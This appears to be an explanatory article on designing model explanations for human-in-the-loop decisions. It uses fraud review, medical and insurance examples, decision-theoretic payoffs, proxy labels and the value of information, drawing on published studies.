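# Building Model Explanations into Human-in-the-Loop Decision Systems

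## What it means to build explanations into a decision system

Many organisations use a machine-learning model to assess a case and leave the final decision to a person. For example, a fraud analyst reads a risk score and approves or declines a payment, or a doctor reads a predicted risk and picks a treatment. This arrangement is called a human-in-the-loop system, and the person who sees the model's output and chooses the action is the decision-maker. Designers often put an explanation next to the output. An explanation is information about why the model gave that output or how the model behaves in general. Research on producing explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

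An explanation is useful in a decision system only if it helps the decision-maker do something better, and often the decision-maker does nothing with it. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that practitioners often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them. They attribute this to a research gap, the lack of an established method for fitting explanations into an end-to-end system with a human in the loop. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), for which Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations, had reported a similar problem. Where organisations used explanations at all, they used them mostly to help the engineers who had built the model, and they had no framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation.

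### Two surveys and how much weight they bear

Moshkovitz and colleagues support their diagnosis with two surveys. For the first, they collected papers from three large machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024, filtered them by keyword, and had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about what each of 617 papers claimed. By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% included a user study, and 56% reported tests of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes.

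The authors checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The percentages are therefore approximate, but errors of that sort would not close the gap between 77% and 11%. The choice of venues matters more, because the survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, which publish user studies more often. The 11% therefore applies to the part of the field that invents the methods.

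The second survey asked people with direct experience of explanation methods about a recent project. The authors excluded nine of the 43 respondents because they had used only inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow directly. Of the remaining 34, 13 (38.2%) had trouble integrating explanations into their workflow, and 15 (44.1%) did not know how to check an explanation's quality. These figures are weak evidence because the sample was small and not random. Even with a random sample of 34, the true value of the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to just over half. In this sample, 70.6% of respondents worked in academia, and the authors acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer.

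Three quarters of the 34 also said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, which suggests the explanations weren't simply discarded. The paper attributes this help to informal use, in tasks such as understanding data and debugging. That seems right, so the problem is probably worst where someone other than the developer has to act on the explanation.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also give three objections to their own agenda. Many existing methods may be so badly broken that researchers should drop them before anyone builds foundations for them. Quick, unrigorous methods can help practitioners now, whereas foundational work may take years. Deep learning methods worked before there was a theory of them, so a consensus about explanations might also emerge from tinkering. They reply to this last objection that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, since predictive performance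 kept improving on shared benchmarks, and explainability has none. This is their best argument, and people building decision systems can use it without waiting for the research programme, because they can measure whether the decisions get better. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They think the field lacks evaluation criteria more than it lacks methods, and they would judge an insight by whether it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made.

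### One payment from start to finish

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a large online merchant's fraud checks in enough detail to follow a single payment through them. Suppose a customer places an order for $200.

The system starts with data about the order: billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the card. Explanations can help a developer find faults in such data long before this order arrives. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) built a fraud pipeline on simulated mobile-money transfers and noticed a suspiciously strong input. The change in the sender's balance matched the amount sent, to within one currency unit, in 99.45% of fraudulent transfers and only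 21.3% of legitimate ones. This was a quirk of the simulator, and a classifier with access to the balance fields scored almost perfectly by exploiting it. If explanations repeatedly ranked those fields as most important, they could lead a developer to the same fault.

Explanations can affect whether a model goes live. One company that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed has risk analysts at its client banks review a credit model's explanations before launch, to check that the model relies on the features a person would use. A correction at this stage applies to every case the model later handles.

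For each order, the model then produces its prediction, a score from 0 to 1000. The merchant's software automatically approves anything under 500 (82.1% of transactions) and declines anything above 617 (3.2%). Suppose the $200 order scores 560. It falls between the two thresholds, so it goes to human analysts, who also review some orders selected by merchant-specific rules. These thresholds limit what explanations for analysts can achieve, since most payments never reach an analyst.

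A separate program now computes the explanation from the model and the order. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested three established programs, LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, which estimate how much each input contributed to the score. If the program misdescribes the model, good design in later steps will not correct the error.

The interface determines what the analyst sees and in what order. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the same review task, separated three levels of information: the transaction data alone, the data with the score, and the data with the score and an explanation. In the later experiment, the explanation appeared below the transaction details and listed the six most influential features, in red if they moved the score towards fraud and in green if they moved it away. The analysts suggested afterwards that the explanation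 could be used to rearrange the screen instead, so they would not have to scan the whole transaction for the relevant fields.

Explanations can help a decision-maker think through a case, not just decide whether to follow a recommendation. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that most research is too narrow because it assumes that the decision-maker receives a recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and either accepts or ignores it. They built tools for doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One tool shows the predicted risk that the patient will need a second-line drug under the treatment plan the doctor selects, and how often clinicians chose that plan for similar patients. The 25 physicians who tried the tools used such information to resolve contradictions in a case or to consider alternatives. Similarly, a fraud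 analyst who sees the shipping address in red might check whether the card has paid for deliveries there before.

The analyst has three actions: approve, decline, or escalate to a senior colleague, who may phone the customer. Escalation usually gets the right answer and costs far more time. An explanation could therefore pay for itself by reducing escalations even if it never turned an approval into a refusal, and it could do harm merely by slowing people down. (In this experiment the explanations did slow the analysts, with no measurable gain in their decisions.)

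The action's value depends on the outcome. Based on the cost estimates of Amarasinghe and colleagues, approving the $200 order costs the merchant $600 if it is fraudulent, counting fees, penalties and the fraud that lax checks attract. Declining it if it is genuine costs $160 on average, from a 50% chance of losing the $200 sale and a 10% chance of losing $600 in future business. The explanation affects these costs only if it changes the action. The merchant is also more likely to find out that it approved a fraudulent order than that it declined a genuine one, because a cardholder will dispute a fraudulent charge but a declined order leaves no charge to dispute.

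The last part is the record. Sharma calls a system auditable if someone can reconstruct which model outputs, retrieved evidence and decision rules contributed to the outcome of a case. For a system with explanations, that means storing both what the analyst saw and what the analyst did. The record also matters to whether the system has a real loop. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that deployed decision systems use models whose training has already finished, and that a real loop exists only where human feedback keeps improving the machine. By that standard, a person's review of the $200 order doesn't create a loop unless somebody uses the record to correct the model or teach the analysts.

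### Kinds of explanation

The red and green list on the analyst's screen is a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the responsibility for the output. This is by far the most popular kind of explanation; 70.6% of the 34 survey respondents had used it. Many versions use Shapley values, a method from game theory that treats the inputs as players on a team and divides the prediction among them. At the credit-risk company that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed, such an explanation might show a loan applicant that age accounted for 55% of the decision, but it would not show the applicant what to do about it.

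Another approach is to show similar or influential past cases. An insurer in the same study wanted to tell drivers which earlier drivers had most influenced the prediction behind their premium. It used influence functions, which estimate how the model's error on one case would change if a given training case had more weight. The computation was slow, and it kept returning outliers who influenced every driver's prediction despite being unlike the other drivers. Because influential cases aren't necessarily similar, a designer who wants comparable cases should search for them directly, as Sharma's pipeline does by measuring the distance to labelled reference cases.

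A counterfactual gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a rejected applicant would have got the loan with $5,000 more income. For a case *x* and a model *f*, the program looks for the case *c* that minimises the distance *d*(*x*, *c*) subject to *f*(*c*) ≠ *f*(*x*). Counterfactuals are the most precisely defined kind of explanation, but they are not always useful, because the nearest *c* may be one in which the applicant is ten years younger.

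Concept explanations replace raw inputs with terms that people in the field already use. To detect drowsy drivers from video, one company trained separate models to recognise closed eyes, yawns and other signs, then fitted a simple model to their outputs, so that a warning could refer to yawning instead of a patch of pixels. Moshkovitz and colleagues object that researchers have never agreed on what counts as a concept. That matters less when the designer picks the concepts by hand, as this company did, than when a program extracts them from a model.

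Language models have made written rationales easy to produce. In Sharma's pipeline, a language model reviews uncertain transactions. It looks up the classifier's score and its attributions, the network of accounts around the payment, and similar cases, then writes a verdict with reasons. On a balanced sample, its verdicts were right 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for applying a threshold to the classifier's score. Most of its disagreements with the classifier turned a correct decision into a mistake, and it gave a coherent rationale for every one. The data were synthetic, but the same risk exists in any system where a reader might mistake fluency for evidence.

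The newest kind of explanation summarises a model's internal features. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites each list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, and people or other models then label the items. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts the standard example. Researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and saw a "Texas" feature become active before the model answered "Austin". When they swapped in a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the label was right.

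Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has one copy of the model turn an activation into prose and a second copy try to rebuild the activation from that prose. Training rewards an accurate rebuild. The method helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data that had made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer some English queries in other languages. Šekrst and Geld object that a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does, much as a catalogue number identifies a book without describing its contents. Anthropic acknowledges that the texts can be wrong, and its researchers look for independent confirmation before fully trusting them.

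### Three purposes that people confuse

The same list of six features could go to the analyst, a developer, or the customer whose order the merchant declined, but it would probably suit only one of them.

The analyst has about a minute to choose an action on this order. A developer trying to fix the model has longer and needs to find patterns across many wrong scores. Explanations of single cases are often hard to combine for that purpose. Engineers at the company that filmed drivers could study heatmaps of one video, but found no meaningful way to combine them across 100 million frames. The customer wants to know whether the merchant had something wrong and how to challenge the refusal. An explanation can succeed for the customer even if the decision stays the same, but that would count as failure for a tool meant to improve the analyst's choices.

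Developers find it hard to distinguish between these readers. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) asked 194 participants in a graduate course to design explanations for a device that nurses or volunteers would use to screen for diabetic eye disease. Most produced explanations that nurses and patients could not have used, and the most common fault was framing them for developers. Stating the purpose of the explanation in the policy they had to follow made little difference. Enforcing the policy increased compliance but did not improve the explanations. The participants had only brief training in explanation and about eight hours for the task, though that may well be more than many working developers get.

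Nahar and colleagues report that patients and other end users tend not to want technical detail. They would rather know that a model is involved, what data it uses, and whether a third party has audited it. Often a person has to tell them. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats explaining as a team's work, with time set aside for it and a person who conveys the explanation to those affected. At the credit-risk company's client banks, that job can fall to customer support.

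An auditor who decides whether a model may go live is also a decision-maker, and the model is the case being decided, so auditing is not a separate fourth purpose. "Enhancing trust", which 58.8% of the 34 survey respondents gave as a goal, is harder to classify. More trust improves an analyst's decisions when the score is right and worsens them when it is wrong, so a designer who aims only to increase trust has not yet specified the explanation's purpose.

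## Specifying the decision the explanation should improve

A designer can state an explanation's purpose precisely by writing down the decision task. The task consists of the actions the decision-maker can take, the possible states of the world, the payoff of each action in each state, and the prior, which is the probability of each state before anyone looks at the case. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) applies this definition from statistical decision theory to explanations. One of its examples is a doctor deciding whether a patient should have a biopsy.

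### The parts of a decision task

Start with the actions, because they are the easiest part to check against what people really do. The doctor can order the biopsy (*a* = 1) or not (*a* = 0). Next come the states: the patient has the disease (*s* = 1) or does not (*s* = 0), and the doctor doesn't know which. The payoff *u*(*a*, *s*) then gives a number to each combination:

- *u*(1, 1) = 1 for a biopsy that finds the disease
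- *u*(1, 0) = 0 for a biopsy on a healthy patient
- *u*(0, *s*) = ε for no biopsy, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1

If the doctor believes the patient has the disease with probability *q*, a biopsy has an expected payoff of *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q*, and no biopsy has a payoff of ε. The doctor should therefore order the biopsy when *q* is greater than ε. A hospital can set ε by asking its doctors how likely the disease would have to be before they would order a biopsy. Many doctors could answer that, though few could say what a missed diagnosis is worth on a scale from 0 to 1. Guo and colleagues set ε to 0.5 for demonstration. For a cancer that is curable if caught early, a hospital would presumably choose a much lower value.

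The prior should be the disease rate among the patients for whom the doctor faces this choice, not the rate in the general population.

The last part is the information, and it helps to list the model's and the person's separately. The model *f* uses features *x*<sub>AI</sub>, such as a chest X-ray, to make a prediction *ŷ* = *f*(*x*<sub>AI</sub>). The doctor may also have features *x*<sub>H</sub> that the model lacks, such as weight loss the patient has just mentioned. The explanation is a function of the prediction and the model's inputs, *z* = *E*(*ŷ*, *x*<sub>AI</sub>), so it can't contain anything about the weight loss. If *x*<sub>H</sub> is important, the explanation should probably help the doctor see what the model has left out.

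Guo and colleagues require only that someone can define the true state and that it is uncertain when the person acts. Their definition therefore also fits an auditor looking for a flaw in a model's training data. The state is the actual flaw, the auditor's action is to name a flaw, and the payoff is 1 for naming the right one and 0 otherwise.

### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that an experiment can show that people decided badly only if it gave them enough information to work out, in principle, the best decision. They imagine a study in which 500 people each decide whether to book 20 flights. Everyone sees the flight's details, a model's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and a figure described as the model's confidence. Some also see an explanation in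 the form of a feature attribution. Everyone starts with $10 and loses 50 cents for each delayed flight they book or punctual one they turn down. The people who see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and the study's researchers conclude that explanations promote over-reliance.

Nobody told the participants how often flights are delayed, and the model's confidence wasn't enough for them to judge how far to trust a predicted delay. Suppose the model reports 80% confidence for 100 flights. It predicts that 80 will be on time and is right about 70 of them, and it predicts that 20 will be delayed and is right about 10. The model is right 80% of the time overall, but only half of its predicted delays are correct. Participants have no way to discover this, so following a wrong prediction of delay isn't evidence of poor judgement. The researchers could still report that explanations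 changed what people did.

Leaving out the payoffs causes a similar problem. In another version of the example, Hullman and colleagues pay $0.50 for booking a punctual flight and $0.80 for avoiding a delayed one, and charge $1 for booking a delayed flight and $0.50 for refusing a punctual one. With these payoffs, a person should refuse any flight whose chance of delay is above about 36%. With equal penalties, the threshold is 50%. A person should therefore refuse a flight with a 40% chance of delay under the first payoffs but book it under the second, and participants who don't know the payoffs have to guess which apply.

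Such gaps are common. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021, and their definition covered the tasks in 39 of them. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. Hullman and colleagues set this standard themselves, and it is strict. But even if the four papers that were too vague to classify had all met it, 25 of the 39 would have failed.

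Professionals may not need to be told the base rate or the payoffs if they know them from their work, but then a test has to match that work. When Jesus and colleagues tested fraud analysts, they balanced the data so that half of the orders were fraudulent, although the real rate among reviewed orders was 15%. An analyst who relied on experience would have approved too many orders in the test, even while applying the right standard for the job. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment at the real rate, suggest that this mismatch may have made the analysts' decisions worse.

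Fully specifying the task also helps identify the problem the explanation should solve. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a person can fall short of the best decision: starting from the wrong prior, misreading the display, combining the prior and the new information badly, and choosing the wrong action given what they believe. An explanation of the model might help people read the display or combine the information. If they start from the wrong prior, telling them the base rate is simpler, and if they choose the wrong action, so is telling them the decision threshold.

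### The fraud-review task in full

The fraud analysts mostly review orders that score between 500 and 617, which the merchant's software neither approves nor declines automatically. The possible states are fraudulent and genuine, and the prior probability of fraud is 15%, the fraud rate among the orders they review. The model presumably uses much of the same information as the analyst. Only escalation can add new information, because the senior colleague can ask the customer.

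For the payoffs, Amarasinghe and colleagues devised a measure called Percent Dollar Regret (PDR). It is the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions, so zero is perfect:

PDR = Σ [ *B*<sub>i</sub> (β + δλ) + *M*<sub>i</sub> α ] *v*<sub>i</sub> ÷ Σ *G*<sub>i</sub> (1 + λ) *v*<sub>i</sub>

*v*<sub>i</sub> is the value of order *i*. *B*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the analyst blocked a genuine order, *M*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the analyst missed a fraudulent order, and *G*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the order was genuine. Each of these three is otherwise 0.

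The Greek letters are estimates. A satisfied customer brings future business worth λ = 3 times the current order. The authors based this on customers returning 2.3 times within a year, and rounded up because they wanted to count several years. Blocking a genuine order loses the sale with probability β = 0.5 and the future business with probability δ = 0.1. The first of these is close to a guess, since the data didn't show how often blocked customers paid with another card. A missed fraud costs α = 3 times the order, a figure the authors chose after consulting the analysts. (The paper lists α as −3, which is its sign as a payoff. The formula adds up losses, so α has to enter it as +3.)

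For an order of $100, these numbers give the following payoffs:

| Action | Genuine order | Fraudulent order |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | $400 | −$300 |
| Decline | $320 | $0 |
| Escalate | $400, minus ten minutes of senior time | $0, minus ten minutes of senior time |

Blocking a genuine order therefore costs $80, and approving a fraudulent one costs $300. Both are half the costs for the earlier $200 order. If the probability of fraud is *q*, declining is better than approving when 80(1 − *q*) < 300*q*, or when *q* is above 80/380, about 21%. This threshold is the same for orders of any size because both costs are proportional to the order's value.

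Maximizing accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, would instead set the threshold at 50%, because accuracy gives both kinds of mistake the same weight. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible would approve an order with a 30% chance of fraud, at an expected cost of $90 per $100, compared with $56 for declining it.

Accuracy and PDR can even lead to opposite conclusions about whether the analysts are worth employing. With 15% fraud, a rule that approved everything would be 85% accurate. Analysts who saw the model's score were 82.2% accurate, so judged by accuracy, the merchant would do better without them. But if fraudulent and genuine orders are equally large on average, approving everything would have a PDR of about 13%, whereas those analysts achieved 8.9%. A team that chose explanations by their effect on accuracy could easily pick one that makes analysts approve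 more fraud.

PDR has a gap too, because it doesn't include the cost of escalation. It is calculated on the assumption that the senior analyst is always right, so an analyst who escalated every order would have a PDR of zero. The experiment adds 600 seconds to the decision time of each escalated order and reports time separately. That is reasonable for an experiment, but it doesn't tell an analyst when to escalate. If ten minutes of senior time cost $10, escalating a $100 order would pay whenever the probability of fraud was between about 3% and 87%, which probably includes nearly every order under review. The analysts who saw the score escalated 2.2%. Senior analysts' time may well be worth more than their wage because it is scarce. If so, the merchant should either put a higher price on it or limit escalations, and write that price or limit into the task.

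### Finding out what people do and need to know

Someone who doesn't know the work closely can easily get the list of actions wrong. Jesus and colleagues had let the same analysts only approve or decline, so their study could not have shown whether an explanation helped by making escalation unnecessary.

In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) present a method for collecting actions and a catalogue of the ones they found. They interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers for 72 minutes on average. The doctors imagined using a system that recommends drug doses for a hospital patient whom other doctors are also treating, and the teachers imagined one that recommends which course a student should take. The interviewers asked about each person's tasks, goals and the people they would need to talk to before showing them a mock screen and asking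 them to think aloud about using it. The buttons did nothing, so the person had to describe what ought to happen. This method suits people who can't name the algorithm they want but can easily say that they would check whether the system had considered another drug.

The resulting catalogue links 60 actions to 12 categories of information in four groups:

- **The model's reasoning:** which variables led to the output, and how other inputs would change it.
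- **How the model was made:** its specification, its creators' assumptions about users, and the sources of its data.
- **The user's surroundings:** outside references such as practice guidelines, the qualifications of the people involved, other users' experiences, and the user's relationships with them.
- **Accountability:** how to get support, and the consequences for the user and for others.

The participants mentioned outside references most often. A feature attribution provides only the first item in the first group, so a designer who starts with an attribution method rules out most of what the participants asked for.

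Mansi and colleagues divide the actions into interactions with the system, actions in the outside world such as calling a pharmacist, and "mental state actions" such as understanding the model or setting expectations. When asked what action some information would lead to, one doctor answered, "I think I would trust the application more." They counted 2,190 mental state actions, 270 external actions and 200 interactions. They argue that any definition of an actionable explanation should include mental state actions because people value them and they affect what people do later.

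That answer is useful in an interview, but for a decision task we also need to ask what the doctor would then do differently. If the doctor would stop checking doses against a reference, that action has a payoff, which could be negative. If nothing would change, the information can't improve this decision, though it might still be worth showing for another reason.

The catalogue is best used as a checklist. Fourteen people described what they would do with a picture of a system, which may differ from what they would do at work, and none was a fraud analyst or a caseworker. Mansi and colleagues illustrate its use with a child-welfare system. The designers might expect a risk score to change which cases workers investigate, then find that workers mainly want to consult a colleague or share their reasons. The designers would then have to revise the action list and probably the explanation.

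### Two existing process models

*A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) describes a repeatable process with three phases. Domain experts list the explanations that regulations or business needs require, engineers build a service that produces them, and the people concerned check the results. The service uses provenance, a record of which data, people and processing steps led to each decision, so an explanation can include information from outside the model, such as where a credit record came from.

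The paper applied the engineering phase to two scenarios, a rejected credit card application and the allocation of school places. It measured the development effort, which could be as low as two hours per sentence of explanation, but left eliciting the requirements and evaluating the explanations to other work. The result shows that a team can build a specified explanation with tolerable effort, but not whether it was the right one to specify. In the school scenario, tailored letters were expected to reduce calls from disappointed parents, which would have been a good benefit to write down and measure.

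In *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) cover more of the process, from identifying stakeholders to collecting their feedback. They developed their approach at BMW for goodwill requests, in which a dealer asks the manufacturer to help pay for a repair that the warranty doesn't cover. An assessor chooses a contribution between 0% and 100% of the cost. Simple rules had settled about half of 688,879 past requests, and people had assessed the rest.

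Asking the stakeholders changed the design. Haas and colleagues had expected them to prefer rule-based explanations, because BMW already used a rule-based system, but they chose feature importance, presented as text. In the first survey, which described the methods only in words, people rated all of them as useful, and Haas and colleagues suspect that many hadn't understood the differences. The second survey included concrete examples and produced clearer preferences.

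Haas and colleagues also tested whether the explanations were stable and faithful to the model, but not whether assessors made better decisions. In the final survey, 23 stakeholders generally agreed that the explanation increased their trust, that they would follow the suggested contribution because of it, and that they could work faster with it. Haas and colleagues present this as a success, while warning that more trust may lead to over-reliance. The survey could not show whether the suggestions were good. BMW funded the study and employed two of its authors but, according to the paper, had no part in its design.

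A builder could reasonably borrow the provenance record from the first process and the example-based surveys from the second. Neither process requires anyone to state a payoff, so the builder has to do that first.

### When the model predicts something else

Another problem is that BMW's model predicts what an assessor would have paid. BMW wants to know what payment would best serve its business, through customer loyalty among other things, and the data don't record that. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term proxy label for the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict, written *Y*, and writes *Y*\* for the outcome the decision-maker cares about. Developers have used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, and managers' reviews for job performance.

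Guerdan and colleagues identify five ways in which the label can mislead:

- **Measurement error:** *Y* differs systematically from *Y*\*, as when a patient needs care but doesn't receive it and so costs little.
- **Intervention effects:** past decisions changed the outcome. If tutoring rescued the weakest students, their records make them look as if they had never been at risk.
- **Selective labels:** the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have been re-arrested if released.
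- **Selection bias:** past decision-makers treated some groups differently, so those groups are over- or under-represented among the recorded outcomes.
- **Confounding:** something missing from the data influenced both the past decision and the outcome.

Only the first problem applies to every task. The others arise when the decision can affect the outcome, which is common in real deployments but rare in laboratory tasks such as estimating the nutritional content of a meal. An explanation that worked well in the laboratory may therefore not have been tested against most of these problems.

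Explaining a model can't fix a bad label, because the explanation only describes how the model predicts *Y*. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives far from a clinic and rarely goes. A model trained on cost gives that patient a low score, and a faithful explanation attributes the score to the small number of past visits. The doctor is likely to find this convincing, since healthy people also make few visits. A more faithful or readable explanation would only make the doctor more likely to accept the mistaken score. An alert doctor might notice that the model is predicting spending, but the model would still need to be trained on a different label.

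Developers should therefore check for this before choosing an explanation method. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, taken from earlier work on child welfare, in which developers imagine that the model predicts its label perfectly and ask what concerns remain. For BMW, a perfect model of the assessors would still reproduce every inconsistency and bias in their past decisions. A second, empirical check is to train the model on one proxy and see how well it predicts others that experts consider relevant. A child-welfare agency could, for example, train the model on placement in foster care and test it on hospital admissions. Good results across several proxies are reassuring, though all of the proxies could share the same fault.

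### Decisions without an agreed payoff

The procedure assumes that somebody can say what a good decision is. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara argue in *DARE* that this is often false. They call a decision ill-defined when its objectives, options, constraints or criteria are missing, ambiguous, or still changing while people make it. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, where people know what they want but not what will happen. Their examples include financial fraud investigation, so the objection applies directly to the task worked out above.

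DARE is a proposal for systems that help people form their criteria. Its name stands for deliberation, agency, resilience and empathy, the four qualities such systems are meant to have. In one of its cases, an analyst looking for money laundering begins with rough rules, such as flagging repeated small transfers within three days. The software turns each rule into a small labelling program, runs the programs on the data, and shows where they contradict each other or leave cases uncovered. The analyst then revises the rules and runs them again. The explanation is the visible link between the analyst's rules and the programs made from them, rather than an account added after a prediction. The proposal is conceptual and its cases are illustrations, so it does not measure whether people who work this way decide better.

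The fraud analysts' experience partly supports the objection. They told Amarasinghe and colleagues that managers often changed their goals depending on the client and the time of year, for example around Black Friday. The experiment's transactions end on 20 November 2019, just before that year's sales, so even a payoff that was right for the data could have been wrong a week or two later.

However, people don't have to agree on a single payoff, because Guo and colleagues show how to work with a whole class of them. When there are two states, each of the simplest payoffs has a single threshold μ, the probability at which the decision-maker switches from one action to the other. Every other payoff is equivalent to a combination of these. So if one source of information is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is at least as good under any payoff. Where people can't agree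 on μ, Guo and colleagues suggest a worst-case analysis, which uses the threshold at which the information is worth least.

The worst case across every threshold from 0 to 1 is too pessimistic to be useful. If the model never puts the probability of fraud below 2%, a merchant who blocks at 1% will block every order, whatever information the model provides. The designer should instead ask for the range of payoffs that reasonable people in the organisation would defend. Suppose the merchant's managers agree on the cost of blocking a genuine order but think that a missed fraud could cost anywhere from 1.5 to 6 times the order's value. The threshold then lies between about 12% and 35%. The managers disagree about whether to approve or decline an order only when its probability of fraud falls within that range, and the designer can check whether an explanation helps at both the 12% and 35% thresholds.

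This addresses disagreement about how much outcomes matter, but it doesn't help when people can't say which outcomes count. In Chatzimparmpas and Dimara's other case, a city is deciding where to put shade trees and water sprays before a heatwave, and the planners are still negotiating their goals. Some critics also worry about "value collapse", in which a clear numerical target leads people to neglect whatever it leaves out. Hullman and colleagues reply that we learn little about people's values when they behave differently because nobody explained the task. They suggest that researchers first run an exploratory study to find out what people in the setting care about, then run an experiment that gives new participants a payoff based on the findings.

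The same two steps would work in an organisation. A process like DARE's could produce the criteria, and the team could then hold them fixed during a trial and revise them afterwards. If the people responsible can't agree on criteria even for that long, the team can still measure whether an explanation changes what people do but has no grounds for calling the change an improvement.

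## Estimating how much an explanation could help

Once a team has written down the decision task, it can estimate, before building an explanation, how much one could improve people's decisions. Guo and colleagues divide this estimate into three quantities. The theoretic value is the most an ideal decision-maker could gain from the information about a case. The complementary value is the part of that gain that people miss when they work without the explanation. The behavioural value is how much better people decide when they see the explanation.

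### The ideal decision-maker

Suppose reviewers must allow or block each of 100 cases, 20 of which are bad. Missing a bad case costs 3, and blocking a good one costs 1. Someone who knows only these numbers has to treat every case the same way. Allowing everything costs 20 × 3 = 60 and blocking everything costs 80, so the best choice is to allow everything. The resulting payoff, −60, is the baseline. In symbols:

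R<sub>∅</sub> = max<sub>a</sub> E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

Here E is the average over the possible states, weighted by the prior, and max<sub>a</sub> means choosing the action with the highest average payoff.

Now suppose the reviewers' screen shows a flag on 30 of the cases, and 16 of those 30 are bad. An ideal decision-maker knows these frequencies and picks the best action for each group. Blocking is worthwhile when the probability *q* that a case is bad exceeds 25%, because 3*q* is then greater than 1 − *q*. About 53% of the flagged cases are bad, so the ideal decision-maker blocks them all, which costs 14 for the good cases among them. Only 4 of the 70 unflagged cases are bad, so the ideal decision-maker allows those, at a cost of 12. The total cost is 26, and the payoff of −26 is the benchmark:

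R<sub>X</sub> = E<sub>x</sub>[ max<sub>a</sub> E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *x*] ]

The only change from the baseline is that the decision-maker sees the case information *x* before choosing. The theoretic value is R<sub>X</sub> − R<sub>∅</sub>, which is 34 in this example.

This formula doesn't include the explanation, so a team can calculate the theoretic value before choosing an explanation method. The calculation needs only the payoffs and a set of past cases with known outcomes. If the result is small compared with the baseline, nobody can gain much by telling cases apart, and the team should look for a different decision to improve.

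Information can also predict the outcome well without improving the decision. Suppose a second signal splits the 70 unflagged cases into two groups, one of 20 with 3 bad cases and one of 50 with 1. The risks are 15% and 2%, but both are below 25%, so the best action is still to allow all 70 cases. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) makes this point about human expertise. People may know something that an algorithm has missed, but their knowledge improves the decision only if it changes the best action.

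### Why an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a case's features and the model's prediction is redundant for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Suppose Ana has the features and the prediction, and Ben has those and the explanation. Ben can't do worse than Ana, because he can ignore the explanation. Ana can't do worse than Ben either, because she can compute the explanation herself and then do whatever he would have done. Their expected payoffs are therefore equal:

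R<sub>X∪Ŷ∪Z</sub> = R<sub>X∪Ŷ</sub>

The published proof reaches the same conclusion through a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one source of information is at least as useful as another. By the same reasoning, the prediction is also redundant for an ideal decision-maker who has all the model's inputs. Some explanation programs, including LIME, sample at random and can explain the same case differently each time, but their explanations still wouldn't help Ana, since she could run the program herself.

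The result depends on the strong assumptions that Ana knows the joint distribution (how often each combination of features, prediction and true state occurs) and can do any calculation instantly. It also applies only to explanations that add no outside information. For example, a note that a credit record came from a disputed source could help even Ana.

Real people are not like Ana, so explanations can still help them. But a designer who expects a benefit is assuming that people fall short of the ideal, and should be able to say how. Guo and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In the first, people take in the features only imprecisely. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the transactions in the fraud experiment had 112 features. An analyst with about a minute can't weigh them all, but a list of six might make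 the relevant ones easier to find. In the second, people have accurate beliefs but sometimes choose the wrong action. An explanation could help them judge when the model's recommendation is probably right and follow it then.

People who don't know how the features or predictions relate to the outcome are harder to help. If a new reviewer learns that the model relied on device type but doesn't know whether device type matters, they have no reason to change their decision. The explanation has to give this reviewer direct information about the true state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Similar past cases with their outcomes may also help, because they teach the reviewer part of what Ana already knows.

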